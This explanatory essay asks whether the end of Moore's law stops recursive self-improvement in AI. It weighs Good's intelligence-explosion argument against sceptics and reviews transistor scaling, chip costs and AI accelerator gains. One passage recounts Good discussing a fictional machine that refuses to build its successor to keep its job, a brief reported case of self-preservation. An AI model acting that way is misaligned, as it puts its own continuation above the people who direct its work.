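# Whether the end of Moore's law blocks recursive self-improvement in AI systems

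## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that this process could speed up with every round and produce systems far more intelligent than humans.

A standing objection from some critics is that the self-improvement of AI systems will end when Moore's law does, or will never start. AI systems run on computer chips, which calculate using electronic switches called transistors. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, at the lowest cost per transistor, doubles about every two years, and chips improved at that pace for half a century. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the best circuits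 had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, which is 25 doublings in 50 years. Engineers cannot shrink a transistor below the size of an atom, so this way of improving chips has to end.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of recursive self-improvement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

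The argument has no premise about how fast chips improve. Good told his readers to expect no discussion of transistors or diodes, though he did foresee great advances in miniaturisation by 1980. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably need a very large number of parts working at once, as the brain does. He treated hardware as something one buys, and guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. He also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong, but the argument does not depend on the date.

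Recursive self-improvement does not imply any particular pace. Each machine may design a slightly better one, and the whole sequence may still be slow. Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months. If every later doubling also takes twelve months, growth is exponential, and a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) takes ten years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under 24 months. In theory, an infinite number of doublings fit into 24 months, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24. Mathematicians call this second pattern hyperbolic growth.

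An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement in which each round of progress comes faster than the last. Steady exponential growth does not qualify under this definition, but Thorstad notes that some authors use an exponential model, although the most common model is hyperbolic. In the hyperbolic model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at month 18.

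### Compute and the three feedback loops

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step on a chip. The compute that goes into training an AI system is a product of four things:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real program achieves. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Moore's law mainly affects the speed of each chip and the cost of that speed, while the number of chips, their utilisation and the running time can increase without it.

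Better software also lets the same chips accomplish more. If a new training method reaches the same result with a quarter of the calculation, each chip does the work of four. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Researchers usually count gains in effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

There are accordingly several ways for AI systems to raise effective compute, and Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, sorts them into three feedback loops:

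- In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, data and training methods while the hardware stays fixed.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI systems improve the design and manufacturing technology of chips. This is the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits.
- In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more factories, chips and power plants.

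Forethought distinguishes three kinds of explosion by the loops they need: software alone, software and chip technology, or all three loops. The end of transistor scaling would directly affect the chip-technology loop. It would affect the software loop only if software research requires a growing supply of compute.

### Two forecasts that people often run together

Much of the popular case for a coming "singularity" rests on hardware trends. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He extended the curve and forecast machine intelligence far beyond the human level. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts an AI able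 to do everything a human can do by 2029, and a billionfold multiplication of human intelligence through merging with machines by 2045.

The evidence for this forecast is the growth of hardware. If calculation stops getting cheaper, there is no trend left to extend, so the end of Moore's law directly threatens the forecast. Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would die "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. But he argued that integrated circuits were only the fifth technology to carry the trend, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. In Edge's *The Singularity* he named the sixth, massively parallel computing in three dimensions, and said it would arrive well before Moore's law ran out.

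The end of Moore's law refutes Kurzweil only if no other technology takes over. His support for a successor is rather thin. Four past transitions from one technology to the next are too few to establish a law. He also argues that pressure for new research rises as the end of a technology becomes apparent, which explains why people would look for a successor but doesn't show that they would find one.

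Good's loop depends instead on AI systems doing research, with hardware as one input among others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has said that two opposing effects set the pace of an intelligence explosion. Each improvement in AI makes AI systems better at finding more improvements, but the easiest improvements are found first. MIRI added that the predominant view in the field was that software, not hardware, was the bottleneck. This is a report of opinion, not a measurement, but it explains why someone can accept everything chip engineers say about atoms and heat and still believe Good's argument. A critic who cites the end of Moore's law has to show that AI research itself depends on hardware that keeps improving.

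### The sceptical argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case from Moore's law to the failure of self-improvement runs as follows.

1. Transistor scaling is ending.
2. Nothing replaces it as a source of better chips.
3. Total compute therefore stalls.
4. Self-improvement stalls without growing compute.
5. AI systems cannot restart hardware progress in time.

The steps of the argument can fail separately. Transistor scaling could end while another technology keeps making calculation cheaper, as Kurzweil expected. Even without a successor, total compute could grow because companies can build more chips of the same quality. If compute stalled, AI systems could still improve through better software. And even if the critics are right about everything human engineers will achieve, AI systems could find the chip technology that the engineers missed.

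The premises partly depend on each other. If a successor to transistor scaling arrives, the main reason to expect a stall in total compute goes away, although a shortage of money or electricity could still cause one. If software keeps improving on fixed hardware, the supply of capable AI researchers for chip design also grows, which makes it harder to argue that AI cannot overcome the hardware limits in time.

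The argument needs all five premises. A critic who is 80% confident of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 33% confident of all five.

### The argument in its defenders' terms

Few critics present the case as a chain. Thorstad, who gives its most careful academic version, draws a general lesson from the example of Moore's law. He gives five reasons to doubt the "singularity hypothesis", the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. His reasons are that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, research productivity falls as a field matures, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical constraints close off paths of growth, and intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

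The argument from physical constraints starts from the reasons most experts expect Moore's law to end. One reason is limited resources. Packing more transistors into the same area has greatly increased the energy that has to pass through a circuit, and with current technology only so much can pass before the circuit overheats. Capital is also running short, since a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. The other reason is physical. The best transistors measure only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and at that scale they become hard to manufacture and quantum effects begin to interfere. Thorstad concludes that any workable path to better AI will eventually meet resource limits and physical laws "in ways that are not easily surmountable". He allows that people may find ways around a given limit, but thinks growth will probably slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards.

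Thorstad's point about bottlenecks supports this. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mining, factory construction, specialised equipment and large amounts of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Thorstad argues that advocates of an explosion bear a burden of proof that they have not met. His reasons do not show that an explosion is physically impossible. His claim has softened a little. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the working paper (Thorstad, 2022) and calls them "undersupported" in the published version.

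Thorstad's argument is reasonable as a case about the burden of proof, but as a forecast it leaves out the two quantities that matter most: when the limits start to slow progress, and how much progress happens before then. Moore's law held for about 25 doublings before it ran into the problems Thorstad lists. If the research ability of AI systems doubled that many times in a few years, it would count as an explosion by most definitions.

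*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023), a forum post, gives a shorter and blunter version of the argument. Hartmann has a doctorate in computational neuroscience and, he says, little experience of AI safety. He argues that growth in processing power enabled the growth of AI, and that because Moore's law is slowing, AI will level off, as a bacterial culture does when it reaches the edge of its dish. He recognises that the existence of a limit proves little, because a limit that takes effect only after AI has used up the resources of the universe would come too late to help anyone. His claim is that the limits take effect at around the level of present human knowledge, within a factor of ten or so.

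Much of *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* answers two objections. The first is that better algorithms will make up for slower progress in chips. Hartmann grants that the compute needed for a given result has fallen exponentially, but he expects the gains to shrink, as they did for sorting algorithms, where the largest improvements came within a few years and later ones were slight. He adds that faster training is of little use without more data, and that AI developers already use much of what people have written. The second objection is that AI will solve the hardware problem itself. Hartmann responds that new knowledge has to come from experiments, and that physical experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

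The argument is weakest in its answer on algorithms. A reader objected that humans learn from far less data than language models do, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Hartmann conceded that he too had thought this his weakest section, but suggested that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, which would weaken the comparison. That may be true, but it does not show that algorithms are near their limit, and the fourth premise requires something close to that.

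### Three meanings of "block"

Critics and defenders of self-improvement often mean different things by "block" without noticing. The end of Moore's law might prevent acceleration from starting, slow it once it starts, or limit how far it goes.

The end of Moore's law would prevent recursive self-improvement if it kept the time AI takes to double in capability from ever beginning to shrink. A critic needs every premise in the argument to establish this. The stall in hardware progress must also take effect before AI systems do enough of the research to speed up their own progress.

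Slowing an explosion takes much less than preventing one. In the earlier example, each doubling took half as long as the one before, so ten doublings took 24 months. If each takes nine-tenths as long instead, ten doublings take about 78 months. Progress still accelerates, so this meets the definition of an explosion, but governments and companies have six and a half years to react instead of two. Thorstad and Hartmann both stress that a single constraint is enough to hold back growth. They are right if "block" means "slow", because one scarce input can lengthen the timetable even if the other four premises fail.

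Nearly everyone agrees that AI progress has a cap, but they disagree about how high it is. Forethought takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but it calls infinite progress implausible and expects software, chip technology and chip production each to reach a plateau, with progress perhaps slowing long before then. Hartmann puts the cap near the level of a very intelligent person who somehow holds all of human knowledge in mind. One of his readers agreed that progress would level off, but expected this to happen far above the human level. Thorstad gives no figure, and his thesis would still hold if accelerating progress multiplied the abilities of AI systems tenfold and then levelled off.

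## Which parts of Moore's law are ending

People use "Moore's law" for four trends that moved together for decades. Each generation of chips had more transistors per area, and each transistor cost less, switched faster and used less energy per switch. These trends slowed at different times. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2004, and energy per switch has fallen more slowly since about then. Transistors stopped getting much cheaper somewhere between 2012 and the early 2020s, depending on the figures used. Density is still rising, but its growth has been much slower since the late 2010s. The first premise of the sceptical argument has therefore been true of speed for two decades but is not yet true of density.

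### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

All four trends came from making transistors smaller. In a transistor, the voltage on an electrode called the gate controls whether current can flow through a channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) reports that each node cut the smallest dimension on a chip by about 30%, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). New nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s and then every two years until 2014.

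Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, is the rule that links a transistor's size to its speed and energy use. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30% each.

- The transistor switches in 30% less time, so the chip's clock can run about 40% faster.
- Energy per switch is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage) times the square of the voltage. Both fall to 0.7 of their old value, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about a third.
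- Power is energy per switch times switches per second. It falls to about 0.34 × 1.4, or half.
- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each using half the power, so the chip gets no hotter.

The rule requires the voltage to keep falling, but the decline nearly stopped in the early 2000s. At a fixed voltage, a 30% shrink reduces the energy per switch by only about 30%. If the clock still speeds up by 40%, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per area doubles with every node. Flamm dates the breakdown to 2003–4, when chipmakers could no longer remove the heat without expensive cooling. The clock speed of Intel's fastest processors then stayed at or below 4 GHz for years. On standard tests of integer arithmetic, the speed of Intel's desktop processors rose by 58% a year in the late 1990s, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

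Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Many programs are hard to divide among cores, but the large matrix calculations in AI divide easily, so AI lost less than most software when clock speeds stopped rising. Heat still limited this approach, because doubling the number of transistors in the same area produces about 40% more heat at a fixed clock speed, even if each transistor uses only 70% as much energy. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 chips might have to keep up to half of their cores switched off at any time.

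Energy per switch has nevertheless kept falling. IRDS (2016), a roadmap from the engineering association IEEE, forecast that it would fall about 36% per node up to 2030, roughly half the reduction that Dennard scaling would give. It also forecast that circuit speed would rise 22% per node, but only 9% for circuits with the most tightly packed wires. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals and may limit the gain from faster transistors.

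### Leakage, noise and the limits of light

Voltage stopped falling because of leakage, the current that still flows when a transistor is off. The gate turns the transistor off by raising an energy barrier in the channel, but heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. At room temperature, lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts reduces this current at most tenfold, as Intel's head of manufacturing explains in the conference paper *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016). A transistor that turns on at 300 millivolts therefore leaks at least a hundred-thousandth of its turn-on current when the gate is at zero. Lowering the turn-on voltage to 240 millivolts makes the leakage ten times larger in each of a chip's billions of transistors. This limit comes from temperature, so making the transistor smaller doesn't relax it. Holt adds that performance suffers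 badly when the supply voltage drops below about half a volt.

Shrinking transistors also causes a second kind of leakage. When the source and drain are close together, the voltage on the drain lowers the barrier between them, and the gate loses control of the channel. Engineers have responded by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In 2011 Intel introduced the FinFET, in which the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides. The newest chips use gate-all-around transistors, in which the channel is a stack of thin sheets with the gate on every side. Imec, a Belgian research institute that develops future chip technology with the main manufacturers, explains in *The near-term logic technology roadmap* that this improves control even when the channel is very short.

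No gate design prevents tunnelling, a quantum effect by which electrons pass through a thin enough barrier. It first became a problem in the insulating layer beneath the gate, which manufacturers solved with new insulators that work just as well when thicker. In the channel, tunnelling becomes serious at lengths of a few nanometres (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). A 2023 article in Asterisk magazine cites a 2015 estimate that gates cannot get shorter than 4 or 5 nm, though the figure depends on the material. Researchers are already close to that limit. According to the trade journalist Dave Lammers, an Intel team made a transistor with a 6 nm gate and a channel 3 nm thick, and found that electrons moved less freely in thinner channels.

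Thermal noise sets a minimum energy for switching a transistor. If the switching energy drops to about the energy of random thermal motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself. Present chips use far more energy per switch than this, so thermal noise limits future progress but does not explain the slowdown so far.

The remaining obstacle is printing the pattern. Chipmakers shine light through a mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, onto a light-sensitive layer on the silicon. The closest line spacing a single exposure can print is about half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The best machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At the usual aperture of 0.33, the limit is about 20 nm. New machines with an aperture of 0.55 lower it to about 12 nm. Wccftech gives a spacing of 24–26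 nm for the finest wires today and 20–22 nm for the generation due in 2028, which is about the limit of the 0.33 machines. Manufacturers can print finer patterns by splitting a pattern across several exposures, but each exposure adds cost and another chance for error. X-rays have a shorter wavelength, but Asterisk points out that they scatter electrons and blur the image.

### What "2 nm" measures

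Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* explains that node names lost their connection to transistor dimensions years ago and now mark generations. Nothing on a "2 nm" chip has to be 2 nm wide. Below 2 nm, the names switch to ångströms (tenths of a nanometre), so A14 is the "1.4 nm" node.

Engineers instead measure the gate pitch, which is the distance from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring wires. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) gives a gate pitch of 51 nm and a smallest metal pitch of 28 nm for TSMC's 5 nm node. TSMC's first 3 nm process reduced the gate pitch to 45 nm, a cut of 12%, whereas a reduction from 5 nm to 3 nm would be 40%. Thorstad's remark that the best transistors are only about ten atoms across is roughly right for the thinnest layer inside a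 transistor, but the distance from one gate to the next is still about 200 silicon atoms.

Chips got denser anyway because engineers redesigned the standard cells, the small blocks they use to build logic circuits. A shorter cell has room for fewer wires and fins, so each fin has to carry more current. Jones (2020), in *Economics in the 3D Era*, estimated that TSMC's density rose from 36 million transistors per square millimetre at the 16 nm node, which entered production in 2015, to 102 million at the 7 nm node, which followed in 2017. Later gains were smaller. Patel and Ahmad estimated that logic density improved by about 52% at the 5 nm node in 2020, although TSMC had claimed 84%. The main 3 nm process added 56% at best in 2023. These last two steps each took about three years, so density was doubling roughly every five years.

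SRAM, the fast memory on a chip, has shrunk less than logic. A memory cell at the 5 nm node takes up 0.021 square micrometres. TSMC's first 3 nm process reduced this by 5% but yielded too few working chips, and the main version went back to 0.021. Memory cells cannot shrink by giving up fins as logic cells can, according to TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?*. A chip that is 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits therefore gained only about 30% in density from the move to 3 nm.

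### The dispute over cost

The cost of a transistor is the cost of processing each unit of silicon area multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. For decades that area halved at each node while the processing cost per unit area rose only slowly. Flamm estimates that the cost of a transistor fell 20–30% a year as a result. Printing chips on larger silicon discs, called wafers, helped hold processing costs down. Wafer size last increased around 2002. Intel expected another increase at its 22 nm node in 2012, but it never happened.

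The best-known claim that costs are rising comes from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). In its figures, which Asterisk reproduces, cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 at the 28 nm node and has risen since. *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016) reports a talk by Greg Yeric of the chip designer Arm, who traced all the graphs of rising costs to a single IBS report, which used a model because manufacturers keep their costs secret. Milind Shah of Google made a similar claim at a conference in 2023, presenting a chart in which cost per transistor was flat or rising from 28 nm onward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*.

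By contrast, an index that Intel showed to investors, which Flamm reproduces, shows the cost of a transistor falling by 89% between 2002 and 2014. Processing a given area became two and a half times as expensive, but each transistor took up less than a twentieth of its earlier area. Flamm is somewhat suspicious of these numbers because the area per transistor shrinks by the same 38% at node after node, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements. SemiWiki's *Logic Leadership in the PPAC era*, a 2021 talk by Jones, found that costs were still falling and would fall again at 3 nm.

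Much of the disagreement is about fixed costs. Before a company makes its first chip at a new node, it has to pay for a design and a set of masks. Jones puts a mask set at $1.2 million for the 28 nm node and $10.5 million for 7 nm. Flamm cites design costs for an advanced chip of $170 million at 28 nm and $270 million at the next major node. Intel and Jones leave design costs out of their figures for cost per transistor, and Jones also leaves out masks. Flamm thinks the charts that show rising costs probably include both. When fixed costs are included, the trend depends on how many units are sold. In Yeric's calculation, cost per transistor kept falling for a product that sells 100 million units but was much flatter for one that sells 300,000.

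According to *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020), the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half once the manufacturer has fully depreciated its equipment, which takes TSMC five years. An old node therefore looks cheap beside a new one unless the comparison assumes a new factory for both, as Jones's does.

For chips that sell in large numbers, the cost per transistor probably kept falling well past 28 nm. The decline has slowed since, even in estimates that count only manufacturing costs. Patel and Ahmad calculated that a 3 nm wafer cost about 35% more than a 5 nm wafer and held at best 56% more transistors, or about 15% more per dollar. They called this the weakest improvement in over 50 years. For a typical chip, with 30% more transistors, the cost per transistor did not fall.

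Reports on the 2 nm node differ mainly about its price. Design & Reuse expected wafers to cost at least $30,000, an increase of 50%, while PhoneArena reported an increase of 10–20%. Density has to rise by the same percentage as the wafer price to keep the cost per transistor constant, so the first report implies a clear increase in that cost and the second could mean little change. For large AI chips, *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 to make at the 5 nm node and will cost roughly $11 at A16, including the cost of the many large chips lost to defects. The estimate comes from a consultancy's private model, and Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the amount. If the direction is right, each new generation of AI chips now costs more per transistor. Buyers may still prefer the newer chips, because they pay for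 calculations and electricity as well as for transistors.

### The roadmaps in 2026

TSMC switched to gate-all-around transistors at its 2 nm node, N2, which was due to start volume production in late 2025. Intel calls its version RibbonFET. The next major change is to deliver power from the back of the chip. Until now, power lines and signal wires have shared the limited space on the front. TSMC plans to move the power lines to the back for its A16 process, which has been delayed to 2027 according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The table lists the later processes, as announced by TSMC (2025 for A14, 2026 for the rest).

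| Process | Planned production | Claimed change |
|---|---|---|
| N2U | 2028 | 2–3% denser than N2P, an improved N2, and 3–4% faster or 8–10% less power |
| A14 | 2028 | Over 20% denser than N2, and up to 15% faster or up to 30% less power |
| A13 | 2029 | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power delivery from the back |

If density rises by 20% in the three years from N2 to A14, then at that rate it doubles in about eleven years, compared with two under Moore's law. Energy efficiency is improving faster. A 30% reduction over the same three years would halve the energy of a calculation in about six years. But "up to 30%" is TSMC's best case, and the company's density claim for its 5 nm node turned out to be far too high.

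Imec looks further ahead. In its 2026 roadmap, as Tom's Hardware reports it, the gate pitch stops shrinking at A10 in 2030, but new nodes continue as far as A3 in 2038. After A10, more of the gain in density has to come from shorter cells, according to TrendForce (2026). Logic circuits use two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. From the A7 node, imec expects manufacturers to build one on top of the other. This stacked pair, or CFET, would let cells become much shorter without any reduction in the gate pitch. (Stacking whole finished chips is a separate technique.)

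Stacked pairs are still at an early stage. Lammers reports that TSMC researchers built a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, from one stacked pair at a gate pitch of 48 nm. In December 2025 they presented a ring of 101 inverters, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). They also presented the smallest SRAM cell so far, so stacking may let memory shrink again. IBM's own design staggers the two transistors. TechInsights' *IBM's NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* (2026) reports that this design has twice the density of IBM's 2021 device, and argues that it extends the roadmap to between 2040 and 2050. That is a generous reading of a demonstration, because a commercial chip needs tens of billions of transistors that nearly all work.

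Manufacturers also disagree with the institutes about when they will need high-aperture lithography. Imec says its joint laboratory with ASML has shown that the new machines can fully support A10. TSMC has no plans to use them for any process through 2029, and presumably expects to use repeated exposures on the machines it already owns.

### Forecasts of the end

Predictions that scaling would end have a poor record. In 2014, most put the end at the 7 nm node and the year 2020, according to Design & Reuse (2014), but TSMC was mass-producing 5 nm chips by 2020. Scaling also continued past 2019, the limit Kurzweil had given. In 2016, Holt reportedly expected Intel to need a new kind of device within four or five years, and named tunnelling transistors and spintronics as candidates. Ten years later, neither is in TSMC's plans to the end of the decade. Holt noted in his own 2016 paper that Gordon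 Moore could originally see ten years ahead, and that the horizon was still about ten years fifty years later.

In 2023, the Asterisk article predicted "less than a decade left of shrinking transistor sizes". It based this on the minimum gate length, which it expected chipmakers to reach by 2030, and on the limits of lithography, which the head of the IEEE roadmap expected around 2029. Three years on, the forecast looks about right if "size" means the spacing of gates, which imec now expects to stop shrinking in 2030. Density will keep rising, and the article did not claim otherwise, but its suggestion that stacking could raise density at least tenfold by 2030 now looks far too optimistic.

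Other forecasts have also been too optimistic. In 2020, Jones expected Intel, Samsung and TSMC all to be using stacked pairs by 2025. An earlier imec roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, introduced them with A10 in 2028. Imec has since delayed A10 by two years and moved stacked pairs to the node after it, in about 2033. An earlier edition reached A2 in 2036, according to Bits&Chips, while the current one reaches only A3 by 2038. Density will probably keep rising into the 2030s, but the roadmap dates are better read as the earliest likely ones.

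## Faster AI chips without much smaller transistors

While progress in transistors slowed, AI chips became about a thousand times faster in a decade. Nvidia, which earns most of the revenue from AI chips, credits better transistors with a factor of only 2.5. The rest came from designing chips around the calculations that AI systems need. The second premise of the sceptical argument, that nothing replaces transistor scaling, has therefore been wrong so far for AI chips. It could still prove right, because engineers can make most of these design changes only once.

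### Circuits for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying matrices. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and adds up the products. Developers run these calculations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were first designed for video games and do many simple calculations at once.

Before a chip can calculate, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers to work on. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, estimates that these preparatory steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction on a GPU. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the product to a running total takes 1.5 picojoules, so the preparatory steps account for about 95% of the energy used by that instruction.

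Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more arithmetic. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, circuits that multiply two four-by-four matrices and add the result to a third in one instruction. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction performs 128 operations. The table gives the energy per operation, calculated from Dally's figures.

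| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 30 | 4.5 |
| Four-by-four matrix multiplication | 128 | 110 | 30 | 1.1 |

Energy per operation falls by a factor of 14. None of this reduction comes from better transistors, because Dally scales all the energies to the same 45 nm process. In a talk published in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), he said that the overhead on a CPU is about a hundred times larger than on a GPU.

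### Shorter numbers

Nvidia's GPUs of 2012 did their AI calculations with 32-bit numbers, the format that graphics required. In each number, one bit gives the sign, eight set the range and 23 set the precision (StatNano, 2023). AI researchers found that networks were often just as accurate with less precise numbers. Nvidia moved to 16 bits, then to 8, and then to 4 in its Blackwell generation, which went on sale in 2024.

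Halving the number of bits in each number cuts the energy and circuit area needed to multiply them by more than half. Long multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so two 32-bit integers have 1,024 pairs of bits to combine, and two 8-bit integers have 64, a sixteenth as many. Dally's energy figures closely match this ratio. A 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The 8-bit circuit also takes up about a twelfth of the area, so many more fit on a chip. Addition gains less because the energy and area it needs rise only in proportion to the number of bits.

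Four bits can represent only 16 values, too few to cover all the weights in a network accurately. Nvidia's engineers therefore gave each small group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so the 16 values cover only the range the group needs. They also cut off rare extreme values, which leaves finer steps for the rest. According to the summary of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk, Nvidia's 4-bit format is about as accurate as a 6-bit format without these methods.

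### Sparsity and larger chips

Many weights in a trained network are zero or close to it, and multiplying by zero wastes energy. Dally told engineers in 2023 that developers can remove half or more of the neurons from some networks without losing accuracy. But a chip that has to search for zeros may use more energy than it saves. Nvidia therefore designed its A100 chip around a fixed pattern, in which developers set two of every four weights to zero and the chip skips them. This doubles the effective number of operations for the same energy, provided the network still works with half its weights missing.

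Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, doubled its speed more simply, by joining two pieces of silicon, or dies. Each die is the maximum size, which is set by the area a lithography machine can expose at once. The connection between them is fast enough that programs can treat them as one GPU. Dally admitted that Nvidia had "cheated a little bit" by counting this as a faster chip.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

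Dally compared the K20X, a 2012 GPU that performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which performs 4,000 trillion. The next year, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
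| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies instead of one | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

A thousandfold gain is ten doublings. Four came from number formats, 3.6 from complex instructions, 1.3 from better transistors and one from sparsity. Dally's figures of 5,000 times the speed and 1,250 times the efficiency also imply that a B200 draws about four times as much power as a K20X.

Each cause's share of the gain depends partly on how the gains are counted. The Next Platform, a trade publication, attributes only a factor of 4 to number formats, for the reduction from 32 bits to 8, and a factor of 100 to chip architecture. Dally may also give transistors too little credit, because he counts only the improvement in performance per watt. The density estimates quoted earlier imply that TSMC's 5 nm node fit about four times as many transistors into a given area as its 16 nm node. Nvidia needed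 some of that space for its tensor cores, so the new designs would probably have achieved less without the increase in density.

The total is also a vendor's count of peak speed, and it compares 32-bit operations on the old chip with much shorter ones on the new chips. A developer who trains a network in 16-bit numbers without using sparsity gets at most 1,000 trillion operations per second from an H100, a gain of about 250 times since 2012. Patel and Nishball (2025) ran tests on more than 2,000 H100s for *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* and warned that comparisons with Blackwell are less simple than Nvidia suggests.

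Complete training runs give a better idea of the practical gain. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how fast systems train standard networks, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been two and a half years earlier. But better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over that period, so the new chip accounts for only part of the speedup.

### Trends in price and energy use

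Independent estimates show slower growth than Nvidia's doubling every year. Most come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, held the number format fixed at 16 bits and found that speed rose 36% a year. At that rate, chips would become about 22 times faster in a decade, before any gains from tensor cores and shorter formats. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that operations per joule double every two years. Dally's efficiency figure implies faster growth, 81% a year, largely because it counts the change in number formats.

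For developers with a fixed budget, performance per dollar matters more. Epoch AI combined sales, prices and peak speeds for 24 AI chips and estimated that the average dollar bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. An older Epoch AI table cites a historical doubling time of 2.3 years for ordinary processors.

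Epoch AI measures performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same, which removes much of the gain from shorter formats. The estimate still uses peak speeds and the price of the chip, not the whole server. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes them look cheaper than Nvidia's.

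Despite these weaknesses, the trend is strong evidence against the second premise. Bajarin estimates that the transistors in large AI chips are getting more expensive, but buyers still got much more computation per dollar because each transistor contributed more computation.

The cost of using AI is falling faster still. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It attributes the decline to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. If chips improve by 49% a year, that improvement accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the decline, measured on a logarithmic scale.

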